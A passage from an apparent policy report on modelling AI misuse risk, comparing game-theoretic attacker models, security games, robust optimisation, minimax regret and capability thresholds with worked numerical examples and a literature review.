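Terrorists planning a large attack may get only one chance, but someone using a public AI service can ask again after a refusal. If safeguards let through 2% of requests for forbidden help, and the outcome of each request is independent, a person who tries 100 times has an 87% chance of getting at least one answer. If the company closes accounts after ten refusals, that chance falls to 18%, unless the person opens new accounts. An evaluation that reports only the 2% could badly underestimate the vulnerability to a persistent user.

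When attempts take little money or effort, attackers can also use them to find out what works. A criminal can check whether a model writes working attack code before choosing a victim, much as the group in the example can check whether plan B will work. If the model's weights are downloadable, the criminal can do this in private, and the developer gets no warning. Analysts should therefore expect people to attempt the kinds of misuse that already work, and should be cautious about applying an average success rate to those attempts.

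Attackers can use published evaluations to choose the weakest model. Suppose two models are equally capable, and misuse succeeds 5% of the time with one and 1% of the time with the other. If 1,000 attackers divide evenly between them, 30 succeed. If an evaluator publishes the two rates and all the attackers move to the weaker model, 50 succeed, and further improvements to the safer model prevent no misuse. But publication may also push the weaker model's developer to match the safer one, which would reduce the number to ten. The effect depends on whether the attackers or the developer react first. Withholding the results does little to protect a model that is already public, since attackers can test it themselves.

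Other parts of the example fit AI misuse less well. The terrorist group can carry out only one attack, and any switch it makes is complete. Cybercriminals have different skills and aims and can use several methods at once, so a better defence may lead some to switch while others carry on or give up. Defenders can also watch common crimes such as phishing and revise their estimates as the mix of attacks changes. They have no comparable record for biological weapons, and a small group planning a single attack with an AI model's help would be much closer to the group Brown and Cox describe.

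Neither SaferAI nor CeSIA models this kind of switching. CeSIA's figures for the effect of better defences, for example, assume that criminals whose phishing stops working do not move on to anything else.

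## Models that calculate the attacker's best response

Instead of asking experts how likely each attack is, analysts can calculate which attack would serve an attacker best against each possible defence. Cox recommends doing this with a two-level model. The defender works out the attacker's best response to every available defence, then picks the defence that leaves the smallest loss once the attacker has responded. If the attacker wants to do as much harm as possible, the defender solves:

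min over d of max over a of L(d, a)

Here d is a defence, a is an attack, and L(d, a) is the expected loss when that attack meets that defence. Analysts can still calculate L as in the product formula, by multiplying vulnerability (the chance that the attack succeeds) by consequence (the harm if it does). Only the threat term changes, because analysts derive it instead of asking experts for a number. The calculation already assumes that attackers know the defence, so publishing the plan does not defeat it, whereas publishing a ranking of likely attacks can defeat the ranking.

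### Two pathways and one safeguard budget

Suppose criminals can misuse an AI model through two pathways, X and Y. Attempts succeed with probability 0.5 on X and 0.4 on Y, and each success does 10 units of harm. In the past, 80% of attackers used X and 20% used Y. The developer can put all its effort into protecting one pathway, which cuts that pathway's success rate to 0.1, or split its effort, which cuts the rates to 0.25 for X and 0.2 for Y.

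| Defence | Expected harm of an attack on X | Expected harm of an attack on Y | Average if attackers keep to 80:20 | Average if all attackers re-choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect X | 1 | 4 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Protect Y | 5 | 1 | 4.2 | 5 |
| Split the effort | 2.5 | 2 | 2.4 | 2.5 |

An analyst who relies on the old shares will protect X, expecting 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6 units of harm per attack. But if attackers can see the new safeguards and want to do as much harm as possible, they will all move to Y and cause 4 units per attack. If the analyst splits the effort between X and Y instead, attackers can cause at most 2.5 units per attack.

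Real attackers may fall in between. The switching share, s, is here the fraction of attackers who choose afresh when the defences change, while the rest keep to the 80:20 split. The average harm is then 1.6 + 2.4s if the developer protects X and 2.4 + 0.1s if it splits its effort. The two are equal when s = 0.8 / 2.3, so splitting is better once s passes about 35%. A fifth of the attackers who choose afresh were already using Y, so at that point the developer would see only about 28% of all attackers move from X to Y.

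The developer therefore needs only good reason to think that the switching share is above or below 35%, not a precise estimate. Splitting results in 0.8 more harm per attack than protecting X if nobody switches, and protecting X results in 1.5 more than splitting if everybody does. Decision theorists call this extra harm from the wrong choice "regret".

All these figures are averages per attack, so the developer can compare them without estimating how many attacks to expect, as long as the choice of safeguards doesn't affect that number.

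### Attacks on networks

The harm from an attack often depends on what the defenders do afterwards. When a power line fails, for example, the grid's operators send electricity by other routes, so the loss depends on which other lines still work. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006), in *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, add a third level for this:

min over defences of max over attacks of min over operators' responses of the cost

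The defender chooses what to protect, the attacker chooses what to destroy, and the operators then run what remains as cheaply as they can.

Brown and colleagues tried the model on a hypothetical grid with 69 power lines, where the defender could protect eight lines and the attackers could make four attacks. Without protection, the worst attack would cost $915,023 an hour. The best plan protects only two of the four lines hit in that attack and reduces the worst-case cost to $421,028 an hour. A planner might naturally protect all four, but even if the other four protections were used as well as possible, the worst attack would then cost $538,192 an hour, almost 28% more. Under the best plan, the most damaging attack would not hit the other two of the original four lines, presumably because cutting them does the most damage when the two protected lines are cut too.

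Ranked lists of assets can fail for a similar reason. A town with one bomb-disposal truck would station it in the centre, but with two trucks it might choose two other places. The best pair of locations then doesn't include the best single location, so no ranking could produce both answers.

Brown and colleagues also studied the Louisiana part of the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve, which stores oil for emergencies. They calculated that destroying its two storage sites would stop all output, whereas guarding a ten-mile zone around each site would preserve three-quarters of capacity against any plausible number of attacks. These results come from models built with public data, and nobody has tested them against real attackers. In *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments*, Brown, Carlyle and Wood proposed similar models to guide DHS's spending.

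The models assume that attackers know the system perfectly and will do as much damage as they can. Brown and colleagues defend this as prudent, because attackers who know less cannot do more damage to the same defences. But if the analysts underestimate the attackers' resources, for example by allowing for four cut lines when attackers can cut six, the calculated maximum is too low. Brown and colleagues advise defenders who are unsure of the attackers' resources to repeat the calculation for several levels of resources.

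Assuming that attackers know everything also rules out any gain from secrecy. In a model of the border near Yuma, Arizona, the chance of detecting someone who crossed by the best route was 0.04 without new measures. Two checkpoints, road patrols, sensors and a helicopter, all visible, raised it to 0.11. One hidden sensor field and two surprise roadblocks raised it to 0.6. Brown and colleagues doubt the absolute values but consider the comparison plausible, and they expect that people crossing the border would eventually discover the hidden measures.

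### When attackers want something else

Many attackers want money or publicity, and care about the victim's losses only as a means to those ends. The defender then needs to estimate both its own loss, L(d, a), and the attacker's gain, U(d, a), for each defence d and attack a. For each defence, the analyst finds the attack with the largest U. The defender then picks the defence for which the attacker's best attack causes the smallest L.

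This can reverse the advice for pathways X and Y. Suppose a success still does 10 units of harm on either pathway but is worth 10 to attackers on X and 2 on Y. If the developer protects only X, an attempt is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1 to attackers on X and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 on Y, so they stay with X and do 1 unit of harm on average. A developer who assumed that attackers wanted to cause the most harm would have split its effort, and the average harm would have been 2.5 units.

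Attackers' costs matter too. If a success earns 10 on either pathway but each attempt costs 3, protecting only X leaves Y profitable to attack, because an attempt there earns 4 on average before costs. If the defender splits protection between X and Y, no attempt earns more than 2.5 on average, so attackers who care only about profit give up.

Security games are two-level models in which the defender has too few guards to cover every target and varies their positions at random. Attackers can learn how often each target has a guard, but not where the guards will be on a particular day. Sinha, Fang and colleagues (2018), in *Stackelberg Security Games*, give an example with two guards and four targets:

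| Target | Defender's loss, guarded / unguarded | Attacker's gain, guarded / unguarded | Share of time guarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 / 1 | −1 / 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 / 2 | −4 / 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 0 / 3 | −4 / 4 | 50% |
| 4 | 2 / 10 | −5 / 10 | 67% |

With these shares, the attacker's average gain is zero at every target. At target 4, for example, it is 1/3 × 10 − 2/3 × 5 = 0. The defender would prefer an attack on target 1, where the expected loss is only 0.5. Guarding target 1 slightly less often would make it the attacker's best choice, so the standard solution assumes that an attacker with no preference goes there.

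The plan works badly if the analyst has misjudged what attackers want. An attack on target 4 would cause an expected loss of 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 10, or about 4.7. Keeping the guards permanently at targets 3 and 4 would limit the loss to 2 wherever the attacker struck, but an attacker with the gains in the table would then choose target 2 and cause a loss of 2 instead of 0.5. The defender has to weigh a smaller loss if it is right about attackers against a lower maximum loss if it is wrong.

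### Random patrols in practice

Varying a defence can be better than any fixed plan. If the developer in the earlier example could change its safeguards every day, it might put all its effort into protecting X on one randomly chosen day in seven and split its effort on the other six. The average success rate would be (0.1 + 6 × 0.25) / 7 = 0.23 on X and (0.4 + 6 × 0.2) / 7 = 0.23 on Y. Even attackers trying to do the most harm would average 2.3 units, compared with 2.5 under the constant split. This advantage would disappear if attackers could test the day's safeguards before choosing a pathway.

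Los Angeles International Airport began using a security game in 2007 to place checkpoints on its approach roads, and the US Federal Air Marshal Service has used one to schedule marshals since 2009. *PROTECT* (An, Shieh and colleagues, 2012) describes a system that the Coast Guard began using in April 2011 for patrols in the Port of Boston. Risk analysts scored each target by the deaths, injuries and economic damage an attack could cause. The system then chose how often boats should visit each part of the port and what the crews should do there.

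An and colleagues compared patrol records from before and after the change. Before it, crews patrolled much less on one day of the week and more on another, and they did not consistently visit the most valuable targets more often. Afterwards, no day had so few patrols, and crews visited the more valuable areas more often throughout the week. A Coast Guard team playing terrorists judged the new patrols a better deterrent. Crews also began to report illicit activity in the port, where there had been no documented reports before, although the Coast Guard had added no boats or staff.

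The records are good evidence that patrols became less predictable and better matched to the targets. It is unknown whether the patrols prevented any attacks. The mock attackers worked for the organisation whose patrols they were judging, and they had given the crews new guidance, which may partly explain the rise in reports. Crews could also have become better at noticing crime. Sinha and colleagues mention trials against fare evasion on the Los Angeles Metro and poaching in Uganda, where an effect is easier to measure because the offences are common enough to count.

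Some users in Boston found the random schedules hard to trust. One asked why no patrol had started at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. in 60 days. But if each of 60 patrols is equally likely to start at any of 24 hours, chance alone would leave about two hours without a patrol start, on average.

### Attackers who make mistakes

Earlier security games assumed that attackers always pick their best option. The Boston system assumes instead that better options are more likely but not certain, using a model called quantal response:

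Probability of choosing a target is proportional to exp(λ × expected gain)

When λ is zero, attackers choose at random, and when it is very large, they almost always choose the best target. With Boston's scores, a λ of 0.5 produced close to random choice and a λ of 4 produced close to perfect choice. An and colleagues treated any value in that range as possible and designed the patrols for a λ of 1.5, which gave the best average result across the range.

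In simulations, these patrols did better than ones designed for perfectly rational attackers. The advantage grew when crews departed from the planned frequencies by up to 10 or 20 percentage points. But the simulated attackers followed the quantal response model, which favoured the patrols designed for it. In *A Game of Thrones*, Kar, Fang and colleagues argue that existing models of imperfectly rational attackers have weaknesses that seriously hurt the defender when the two sides meet repeatedly.

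Attackers' mistakes do not necessarily justify going back to fixed shares. For pathways X and Y, assume again that attackers' gain equals the harm they do. If they choose at random, protecting X leaves an average harm of 2.5, and splitting protection between X and Y leaves 2.25. With λ at 0.5, the figures are about 3.5 and 2.3. Splitting is better in both cases, even though the attackers are far from perfectly rational. Protecting X is better only if enough attackers keep using X after it has become much less rewarding, perhaps from habit or because they lack the skills for Y.

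Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, defend the assumption that terrorists are somewhat rational. They cite research suggesting that terrorists tend to use their limited resources where they can do significant damage with a high chance of success. This research supports the claim that terrorists respond to incentives, but doesn't show that they always find the best attack.

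### Probabilities for the attacker's goals

*Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Rios and Banks, 2009) introduced a method for defenders who don't know what attackers want to describe their uncertainty with probabilities. The analyst specifies a range of possible goals, beliefs and resources for the attacker, and calculates the best attack for each combination. The proportion of combinations that lead to a given attack is used as that attack's probability. The defender then chooses the defence with the best expected result.

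Suppose that a success on pathway X earns attackers 10, but the developer knows only that a success on pathway Y earns between 0 and 4, with every value equally likely. If the developer protects X, attackers will prefer Y whenever it earns more than 2.5, because a 0.4 chance of earning 2.5 is worth the same as the 1 unit they can expect from X. The probability that they switch to Y is therefore 37.5%, and protecting X gives an expected harm of 0.625 × 1 + 0.375 × 4, or about 2.1. Splitting protection between the pathways gives 2.5, so the developer should protect X. If Y could earn anywhere from 0 to 10, the probability of switching would be 75%, protecting X would give an expected harm of 3.25, and splitting would be better.

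Adversarial risk analysis still relies on expert judgement, but about what attackers want and believe, from which the analyst derives how likely each attack is. One advantage is that experts can describe the attackers once and have a computer calculate the threat under each combination of defences. Experts who estimate the threat directly would have to make a new estimate for every combination.

Banks, Gallego and colleagues, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, distinguish three kinds of uncertainty a defender may face: how an attack will turn out once both sides have acted, what the attacker wants and believes, and how the attacker makes decisions. An analyst could, for instance, give equal probabilities to an attacker who follows game theory, one who does not think strategically at all, and one who expects the defender not to think strategically.

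Banks and colleagues object to ordinary game theory mainly because it usually assumes common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs, and knows that the other side knows its own. Terrorists and criminals try to hide their aims and beliefs. But Banks and colleagues acknowledge that when attackers see the defence before acting, their method gives the same answer as a game in which the defender assigns probabilities to different types of attacker. In that case, the method contributes a practical way to find those probabilities.

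The reasoning becomes harder when attackers cannot see the defence, because they have to guess it. Rios and Rios Insua give an invented example in which DHS decides whether to put undercover marshals on all flights. A hijacking attempt would succeed with probability 0.1 with marshals and 0.8 without. DHS scores the possible outcomes as follows, with higher scores for better results:

| | No successful hijacking | Successful hijacking |
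|---|---|---|
| Marshals | 80 | 0 |
| No marshals | 100 | 10 |

If p is the probability of an attempt, the average score is 80 − 8p with marshals and 100 − 72p without them, so marshals are worthwhile when p is above about 31%. To estimate p, DHS gives an 80% probability to a class of terrorist that can analyse DHS's decision and 20% to a class whose reasoning it knows little about. For the more sophisticated class, DHS must estimate what the terrorists think DHS will do, which depends on what they think DHS expects of them, and so on. Rios and Rios Insua stop this chain when the defender has no more information to add. They then assign a deliberately vague probability and check whether changing it would alter the decision.

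In another of their examples, the best defense can depend heavily on beliefs about the attackers. A defender has half its resources at each of two sites, and an attack on a site fails with a probability equal to that site's share. The defender can visibly move resources between the sites, but the attackers don't know the original division. If they did, an even split would be best and an attack would fail half the time. But the defender believes that the attackers overestimate the resources at site 1. Using 5,000 simulated draws for each level of uncertainty, Rios and Rios Insua conclude that the defender should move 15% of its total resources from site 1 to site 2. Even after that move, they predict that the attackers will choose site 2 with 94% probability, so an attack fails with probability 0.06 × 0.35 + 0.94 × 0.65, or about 63%.

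The move helps as long as the attackers are more likely to choose site 2 than site 1. If the defender misjudges the attackers' beliefs and they strike site 1, the attack fails only 35% of the time. The even split gives up the possible gain but ensures that an attack on either site fails 50% of the time.

### Models too large to solve

Realistic problems can have too many combinations to check one by one. Sinha and colleagues report that a model for screening airport passengers had more than 10³³ possible defences. In 2006, Brown and colleagues could find the worst attack on a full-sized power grid, but the best defence only for a modest test grid.

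An analyst can reduce the work by adding attacks to the model only as they become relevant. In the X and Y example, with attackers who want the greatest harm, the analyst might start with only attacks on X. The best defence is then to protect X. The attacker's best response to that defence is to attack Y, so the analyst adds Y to the list and finds that splitting is now best. The attacker's best response to splitting is to attack X, which is already on the list, so the search ends. In larger problems, this method can find the answer after examining a small fraction of the attacks, though it may still take too long.

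Analysts can also remove options that make no difference. An and colleagues combined patrols that visited the same areas in different orders and dropped those that were never better than another patrol. For patrols of up to 90 minutes, this cut memory use from 540 to 20 megabytes and running time from 30 to 11 seconds.

Uncertainty about attackers makes the calculations longer, because the computer has to solve the attacker's problem many times for each defence. Rios and Rios Insua concede that fully analysing a complex real problem would become intractable without approximations. Sinha and colleagues wrote in 2018 that most security games in use did not handle uncertainty, partly for this reason. The Boston system allowed for attackers' mistakes but used single estimates of the attackers' gains, and it assumed for simplicity that whatever the Coast Guard lost, the attackers gained. Earlier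 systems had dropped that assumption, because terrorists might welcome the publicity from a failed attack.

### What a model of AI misuse would need

CeSIA's model of AI-enabled cybercrime divides attacks into ten pathways, with success rates and harms for each. To calculate best responses, analysts would also have to estimate what each pathway earns and costs the attackers, and which actor tiers have the skills to use it. They could not use the victims' losses as the attackers' gains, because CeSIA's harm figures include what companies spend on security. The attackers' options should also include giving up or switching to another company's AI model.

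Criminals who want money are probably easier to model than terrorists, because analysts can estimate ransoms and the prices of stolen data. The assumption that an attacker seeks the greatest harm is more reasonable for a group that wants to kill as many people as possible, although the group may misjudge which attack would do that.

Banks and colleagues describe applications of adversarial risk analysis to companies' decisions about cyber risk, such as how much insurance to buy, and to classifiers that attackers try to fool by altering the input. An AI developer that uses a classifier to block dangerous requests has much the same problem, because users can reword a request until it gets through.

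Sinha and colleagues warn that computer networks are harder to model than airports. Software changes constantly, attacks can go unnoticed for months, and attackers may exploit flaws that nobody else knows about. A computer can find the best response only among the attacks that analysts have listed, so a worst-case calculation can miss the most harmful attack. If misusers in the example had an unlisted third pathway, Z, with a success rate of 0.6 and the same harm of 10, those seeking the greatest harm would do 6 units of harm however the developer divided its effort between X and Y.

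## Rules that set safeguards without attack probabilities

Analysts who calculate an attacker's best response don't have to ask experts how likely each attack is, but they do have to estimate what attackers want. Other decision rules can work without either estimate. Robust optimisation and minimax regret compare how defences perform across a range of cases. Capability thresholds require safeguards once a model could help a capable attacker, even if nobody expects one to appear. The case for all these rules depends on the premise that nobody can estimate attack probabilities well enough to base decisions on them.

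### How well people forecast adversaries

Brown and Cox support that premise with Philip Tetlock's 2005 study of expert forecasts. They also criticise the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS), the US military programme that Ezell had cited against them.

Tetlock collected about 28,000 predictions from 284 experts between 1984 and 2003. Collins's *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* explains that participants divided ten points among three possible outcomes. For example, they might be asked whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. Tetlock's own summary, the University of Pennsylvania's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment*, is less harsh than Brown and Cox's. It describes the forecasters as often "only slightly more accurate than chance" and usually worse than simple extrapolation. However, predicting elections and growth rates is very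 different from predicting a terrorist group's choice of target.

ICEWS comes somewhat closer, since it aimed to forecast political instability in Asia 6 to 24 months ahead. According to a presentation by Parus Analytics, it had $40 million in funding for 2007 to 2011, and researchers tested the models on data they had not used to build them. This testing answers Brown and Cox's complaint that the models merely fitted the past, but not their complaint that a model can score well by predicting no change.

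New conflicts are hard to forecast. In *Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future*, Ward, Metternich and colleagues (2013) tested an influential older model on the 33 civil wars that began between 2000 and 2009. The model gave only two of them a probability above 50%. With a cut-off of 5%, it identified 21 but also produced 508 false alarms. Its creators had not built it for forecasting. Ward and colleagues report that their own newer models make accurate monthly forecasts up to six months ahead.

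Skilled forecasters have also done much better than Tetlock's original experts. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out that the 2005 study had no public winners or losers and was not designed to get the best performance from participants. In 2011 the US intelligence community began a tournament with questions such as whether naval clashes in the East China Sea would kill more than ten people. The winning team's best method was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of its daily forecasts. The team put its top 2% of forecasters into elite groups, and their results held up the following year.

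Intelligence analysts can also forecast well in their ordinary work. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, checked 1,514 forecasts from real intelligence reports and found them very accurate. One example, which Mandel gave in *Policy Options*, was a one-in-ten chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, warn against comparing these results directly with the 2005 study, because the two may differ in more than the forecasters' skill.

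This later work refutes the broad claim that experts cannot usefully predict what adversaries will do, but it is much weaker evidence about rare attacks. The tournament used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't). Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of happening each year. A forecaster who says 1% scores 0.00990 on average, and one who says 0.1% scores 0.00998. Their scores differ by less than 1%, although their estimates of expected harm differ tenfold. A forecaster could therefore do very well in a tournament and still be badly wrong about the small probabilities that matter most for catastrophic risk.

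Brown and Cox's premise is therefore much harder to dispute for AI-assisted biological attacks than for common crimes such as phishing.

### Robust optimisation

On the traditional view, people can put a probability on any event, for example by working out what odds they would accept in a bet. Brown and Cox think this logic is sound for one person deciding alone, but that it doesn't work for an official who depends on experts' advice and faces attackers with better information.

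The worst-case rule they recommended for plans A and B is called robust optimisation. The lists of attack probabilities that fit what the defenders know form the uncertainty set, P, and the official solves:

min over d of max over p in P of [sum over a of p(a) × L(d, a)]

p(a) is the probability of attack a, and L(d, a) is again the expected loss from that attack against defence d. If the set contains only one list, this is ordinary expected harm. If it contains every possible list, the official is in effect planning for attackers who know the defence and want to do the most damage.

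Most useful sets lie between these extremes. In the example of pathways X and Y, protecting X leaves an expected harm of 1 unit per attack on X and 4 per attack on Y, while splitting the effort leaves 2.5 and 2. Suppose the developer knows only that 20% to 40% of attackers will use Y. The worst case is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2 if it protects X and 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.4 if it splits the effort. It should therefore protect X. If up to 60% of attackers might use Y, the worst case for protecting X rises to 2.8, and splitting is better. The better choice changes when the upper limit passes about 47%, so the developer still needs evidence about attackers, but only enough to tell whether the limit is above or below that figure.

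Robust optimisation can lead a developer to spend its whole budget on one extreme case. Suppose there is also a pathway W, where only 1% of attempts succeed but each success does 1,000 units of harm, an average of 10 per attempt. Spending the whole budget on W would cut the success rate only to 0.9%. The developer doesn't know how many attackers will use W, so it allows for the possibility that all of them will. Robust optimisation then requires it to spend everything on W, because that reduces the worst case from 10 to 9 units per attempt and no other spending reduces it.

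If 99% of attackers still attack X and Y in the old proportions, this allocation prevents 0.01 units of harm per attack, whereas splitting the effort between X and Y would have prevented about 2.4. The developer could avoid the problem by leaving W out of the calculation or by capping the share of attackers who might use it. But either step requires judging how likely an attack on W is, which the rule was meant to make unnecessary.

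### Minimax regret

An analyst who uses minimax regret works out how much worse each defence does in each case than the best choice for that case. This gap is the defence's regret, and the analyst picks the defence whose largest regret is smallest.

With only pathways X and Y, the largest regret is 0.8 for splitting the effort and 1.5 for protecting X, so the developer should split its effort. Adding pathway W gives these figures for harm per attack:

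| Defence | Nobody switches | All choose afresh between X and Y | All use W | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect X | 1.6 | 4 | 10 | 1.5 |
| Split between X and Y | 2.4 | 2.5 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Protect W | 4.8 | 5 | 9 | 3.2 |

Splitting the budget is still the best choice under minimax regret, although under robust optimisation the whole budget would go to W. Most of the harm on W would happen whatever the developer did, and regret includes only the harm that a different choice would have prevented.

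Minimax regret has a weakness of its own: adding an option can change the choice between the existing ones, even if the new option isn't chosen. Leaving W aside, suppose the developer could block X completely, but doing so would raise the success rate on Y from 0.4 to 0.42. Blocking X would allow 0.84 units of harm per attack if nobody switched and 4.2 if everyone chose afresh. Because 0.84 is now the best result if nobody switches, the largest regret from splitting rises from 0.8 to 1.56. Protecting X still has a largest regret of 1.5, and blocking X has one of 1.7. Under minimax regret, the developer should now protect X instead of splitting, although neither option has changed. Someone who wanted a particular result could get it by adding a suitable option to the list.

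### Thresholds and the attacker who may never come

A company that relies on a capability threshold acts as if an attacker with the relevant skills will appear. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, describes such thresholds as having an "if-then" structure in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). If a model gains a certain ability, the company must assess the danger more closely and strengthen its safeguards. The forum argues that this suits risks that have not yet materialised, because it helps companies avoid paying for safeguards too early or starting on them too late.

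Companies are also better placed to measure capability than threat. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that developers know what their models can do and how customers use them, but governments hold the intelligence on how many malicious actors there are and what they want. A company can rerun a capability test if someone doubts the result, but it has no similar way to check an estimate of how many groups are planning a biological attack.

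Ignoring the likelihood of an attack can make a threshold too strict. Koessler and colleagues note that a dangerous ability may do no harm if malicious actors cannot access the model or if society has improved its defences. In that case, a company that applies the threshold gives up useful services for little benefit.

A threshold also doesn't show how much protection is enough. Suppose attempts to misuse a model succeed 1% of the time without safeguards, and each success does $10 million of damage. One set of safeguards would block 90% of the successes, and a better set, costing $2 million a year more, would block 99%. With 1,000 attempts a year, the better set prevents a further $9 million of damage and is worth buying. With ten attempts a year, it prevents only a further $90,000 of damage, which is less than the extra cost. The model crosses the same threshold in both cases, so the company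 has to estimate the number of attempts or choose the level of protection on some other basis.

The frameworks leave that choice to a separate judgement about the remaining risk. Some companies count only their own model's marginal risk, which the Frontier Model Forum warns can lead to "risk creep". If each of ten successive models raises attackers' chance of success by 10%, no single release looks alarming, but the chance ends up 2.6 times as high. Measuring risk against a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2023, would reveal the increase, but it could also hold back a careful company while less careful competitors went ahead.

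In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reviewed company frameworks that were current in early 2025. None stated how much remaining risk was acceptable or included a process for estimating probabilities. They also object that thresholds cover only the dangers a company has foreseen. Anthropic, for example, left persuasion out of its commitments because it did not yet understand that capability well enough. Anterola and colleagues recount that Anthropic also postponed setting a threshold for cyberattacks and later dropped the category.

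Collman and colleagues want companies to put a number on their uncertainty, including the chance that they have missed something, even if the number is a guess. That would expose a company that continued despite its own high estimate, but outsiders still could not check a low estimate, because guesses about unknown dangers have no track record. Their objection is strongest against treating a missing threshold as a sign that the risk is small.

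### Using risk estimates to place the thresholds

Koessler and colleagues propose that a company or regulator first set a risk threshold, which is a limit on the probability and severity of harm it will accept. It would then work out which model capabilities would push the estimated risk over that limit, and make those its capability thresholds. It would rely mainly on the capability thresholds for day-to-day decisions, because it can test for capabilities more reliably than it can estimate risk.

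Suppose a regulator will accept at most 0.01 additional successful attacks a year and expects 20 attempts. The model may raise each attempt's chance of success by no more than 0.01 / 20 = 0.0005. Experts judge which test results would indicate an increase of that size, and those results become the threshold. If there could be anywhere from 5 to 80 attempts, the permitted increase ranges from 0.002 down to 0.000125, a sixteenfold difference.

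The proposal therefore still requires a threat estimate, but moves it earlier, so people can argue about it before a particular model is waiting for release. It also lets a company set its thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons at a similar level of risk, which is difficult if separate teams choose them by intuition.

Because the estimates are so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues think they should inform capability thresholds but not determine them. A company might keep a threshold that looks too lenient if the capability has large benefits or if it has good reason to distrust the estimate. This is reasonable advice for an honest company, but a less honest one could easily use it as an excuse. They also suggest a firmer rule, which would require a company that exceeds a risk threshold to notify its board or a regulator, or to run further tests. They worry that companies will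 produce artificially low estimates, and suggest asking different assessors about different steps of an attack so that no assessor controls the total.

Someone would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable, and other industries offer little guidance. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the accepted yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

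CeSIA's rule for cyberattacks calls for stronger safeguards once a model can complete the simulated attack on a company network, a threshold that doesn't require an estimate of harm. Anterola and colleagues justify this minimum standard, or "floor", by the change in what models can do, since no model had completed the attack before 2026. They also prefer a boundary at a success rate of zero because a company would find it harder to dispute than one at, say, 5%, which someone would have to justify over 4% or 6%.

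Whether a model crosses the boundary still depends on how many attempts and how much computing power testers give it. A model with a true success rate of 5% has a 40% chance of completing the attack at least once in ten attempts and a 92% chance in fifty. Raising the computing budget tenfold produced gains of up to 59%. The rule therefore fixes both the number of attempts and the computing budget. Anterola and colleagues describe the floor as the lowest in a series, with higher ones for more dangerous abilities.

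However, they use the dollar estimates to decide how strong the safeguards should be. To keep the harm added by AI below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to reduce effective exposure to about 1.5% of a public service's. The target would be about 7.4% with their lowest estimate of existing cybercrime and 0.74% with their highest. A regulator can use the floor to decide when to act without any of these figures, but would need them, or similar ones, to judge whether a company had done enough.

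Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to set a numerical floor for biological weapons. Verbal thresholds are not a reliable substitute. The researchers quote Anthropic's admission, in its April 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.7, that "it is hard to be confident" whether a model passes the company's lower weapons threshold.

### Preparing to recover from any attack

Defenders can also spend less effort on predicting which attack will come and more on recovering from attacks. Brown and Cox favour this approach, which they call resilience. They note that the US government's 2007 homeland security strategy moved its emphasis from managing risk to building systems that keep working, or recover quickly, after a wide range of disruptions. In their view, analysts should calculate where investment would most improve recovery instead of guessing where the risk is greatest.

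Suppose potential victims on pathways X and Y keep good backups, which halve the harm from any successful attack. Without other safeguards, the expected harm falls from 5 to 2.5 per attack on X and from 4 to 2 per attack on Y. The developer would achieve the same reductions by splitting its effort between the two pathways. But the backups also halve the harm from attacks on pathways nobody has listed, and attackers cannot avoid their effect by switching from X to Y.

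Few real measures work so evenly. Backups let a company recover files that a criminal has locked, but they do not help if the criminal has stolen its secrets. Hospitals and medical supplies can reduce deaths, but no recovery plan can restore lives. An AI developer also controls few of these measures, since it can restrict access to its model but cannot maintain backups for every company that criminals might attack. The argument therefore applies mainly to governments and potential victims.

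Private infrastructure owners may have little reason to prepare for attacks. Brown and Cox observe that decades of competition have left American infrastructure lean and fragile. They also criticise a federal terrorism insurance law, which they say weakens private owners' incentive to prepare by protecting them from losses.

Spending on resilience is sometimes easier to justify than spending on a defence against one kind of attack, because resilience also limits the damage from accidents and natural disasters. If a backup system costs $1 million a year and saves $5 million each time a company loses its data, it pays for itself when such losses happen at least once every five years. A company that loses data that often through fires and equipment failures can justify the system without estimating the threat from attackers.

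## What happens when the factors are correlated

Analysts can use thresholds and minimax regret to help choose safeguards without estimating total harm. If they need the total, they have to combine threat, vulnerability and consequence. Cox objects that the product formula does not adjust for correlations among these factors. Two factors are correlated if they tend to rise and fall together, or if one tends to fall as the other rises. Multiplying their averages then gives the wrong total. In the flood example, the product was less than half the true total. The factors in AI misuse can vary far more, so the error can be much larger.

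### The term that multiplication leaves out

Let T be the number of attacks an actor attempts in a year, and V the chance that each one succeeds. Both differ from one actor to the next. For any actor, write T as the average, E[T], plus a deviation t, and write V as E[V] plus a deviation v. The actor's expected number of successes is then:

TV = (E[T] + t) × (E[V] + v) = E[T]E[V] + E[T]v + E[V]t + tv

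Over all actors, the deviations t and v each average zero, so the two middle terms disappear:

E[TV] = E[T]E[V] + E[tv]

The last term is the covariance of T and V, usually written Cov(T,V). It is positive if the actors who try most often also tend to succeed most often, and negative if they tend to succeed least often. When T and V are independent, it is zero and the product of the averages is correct.

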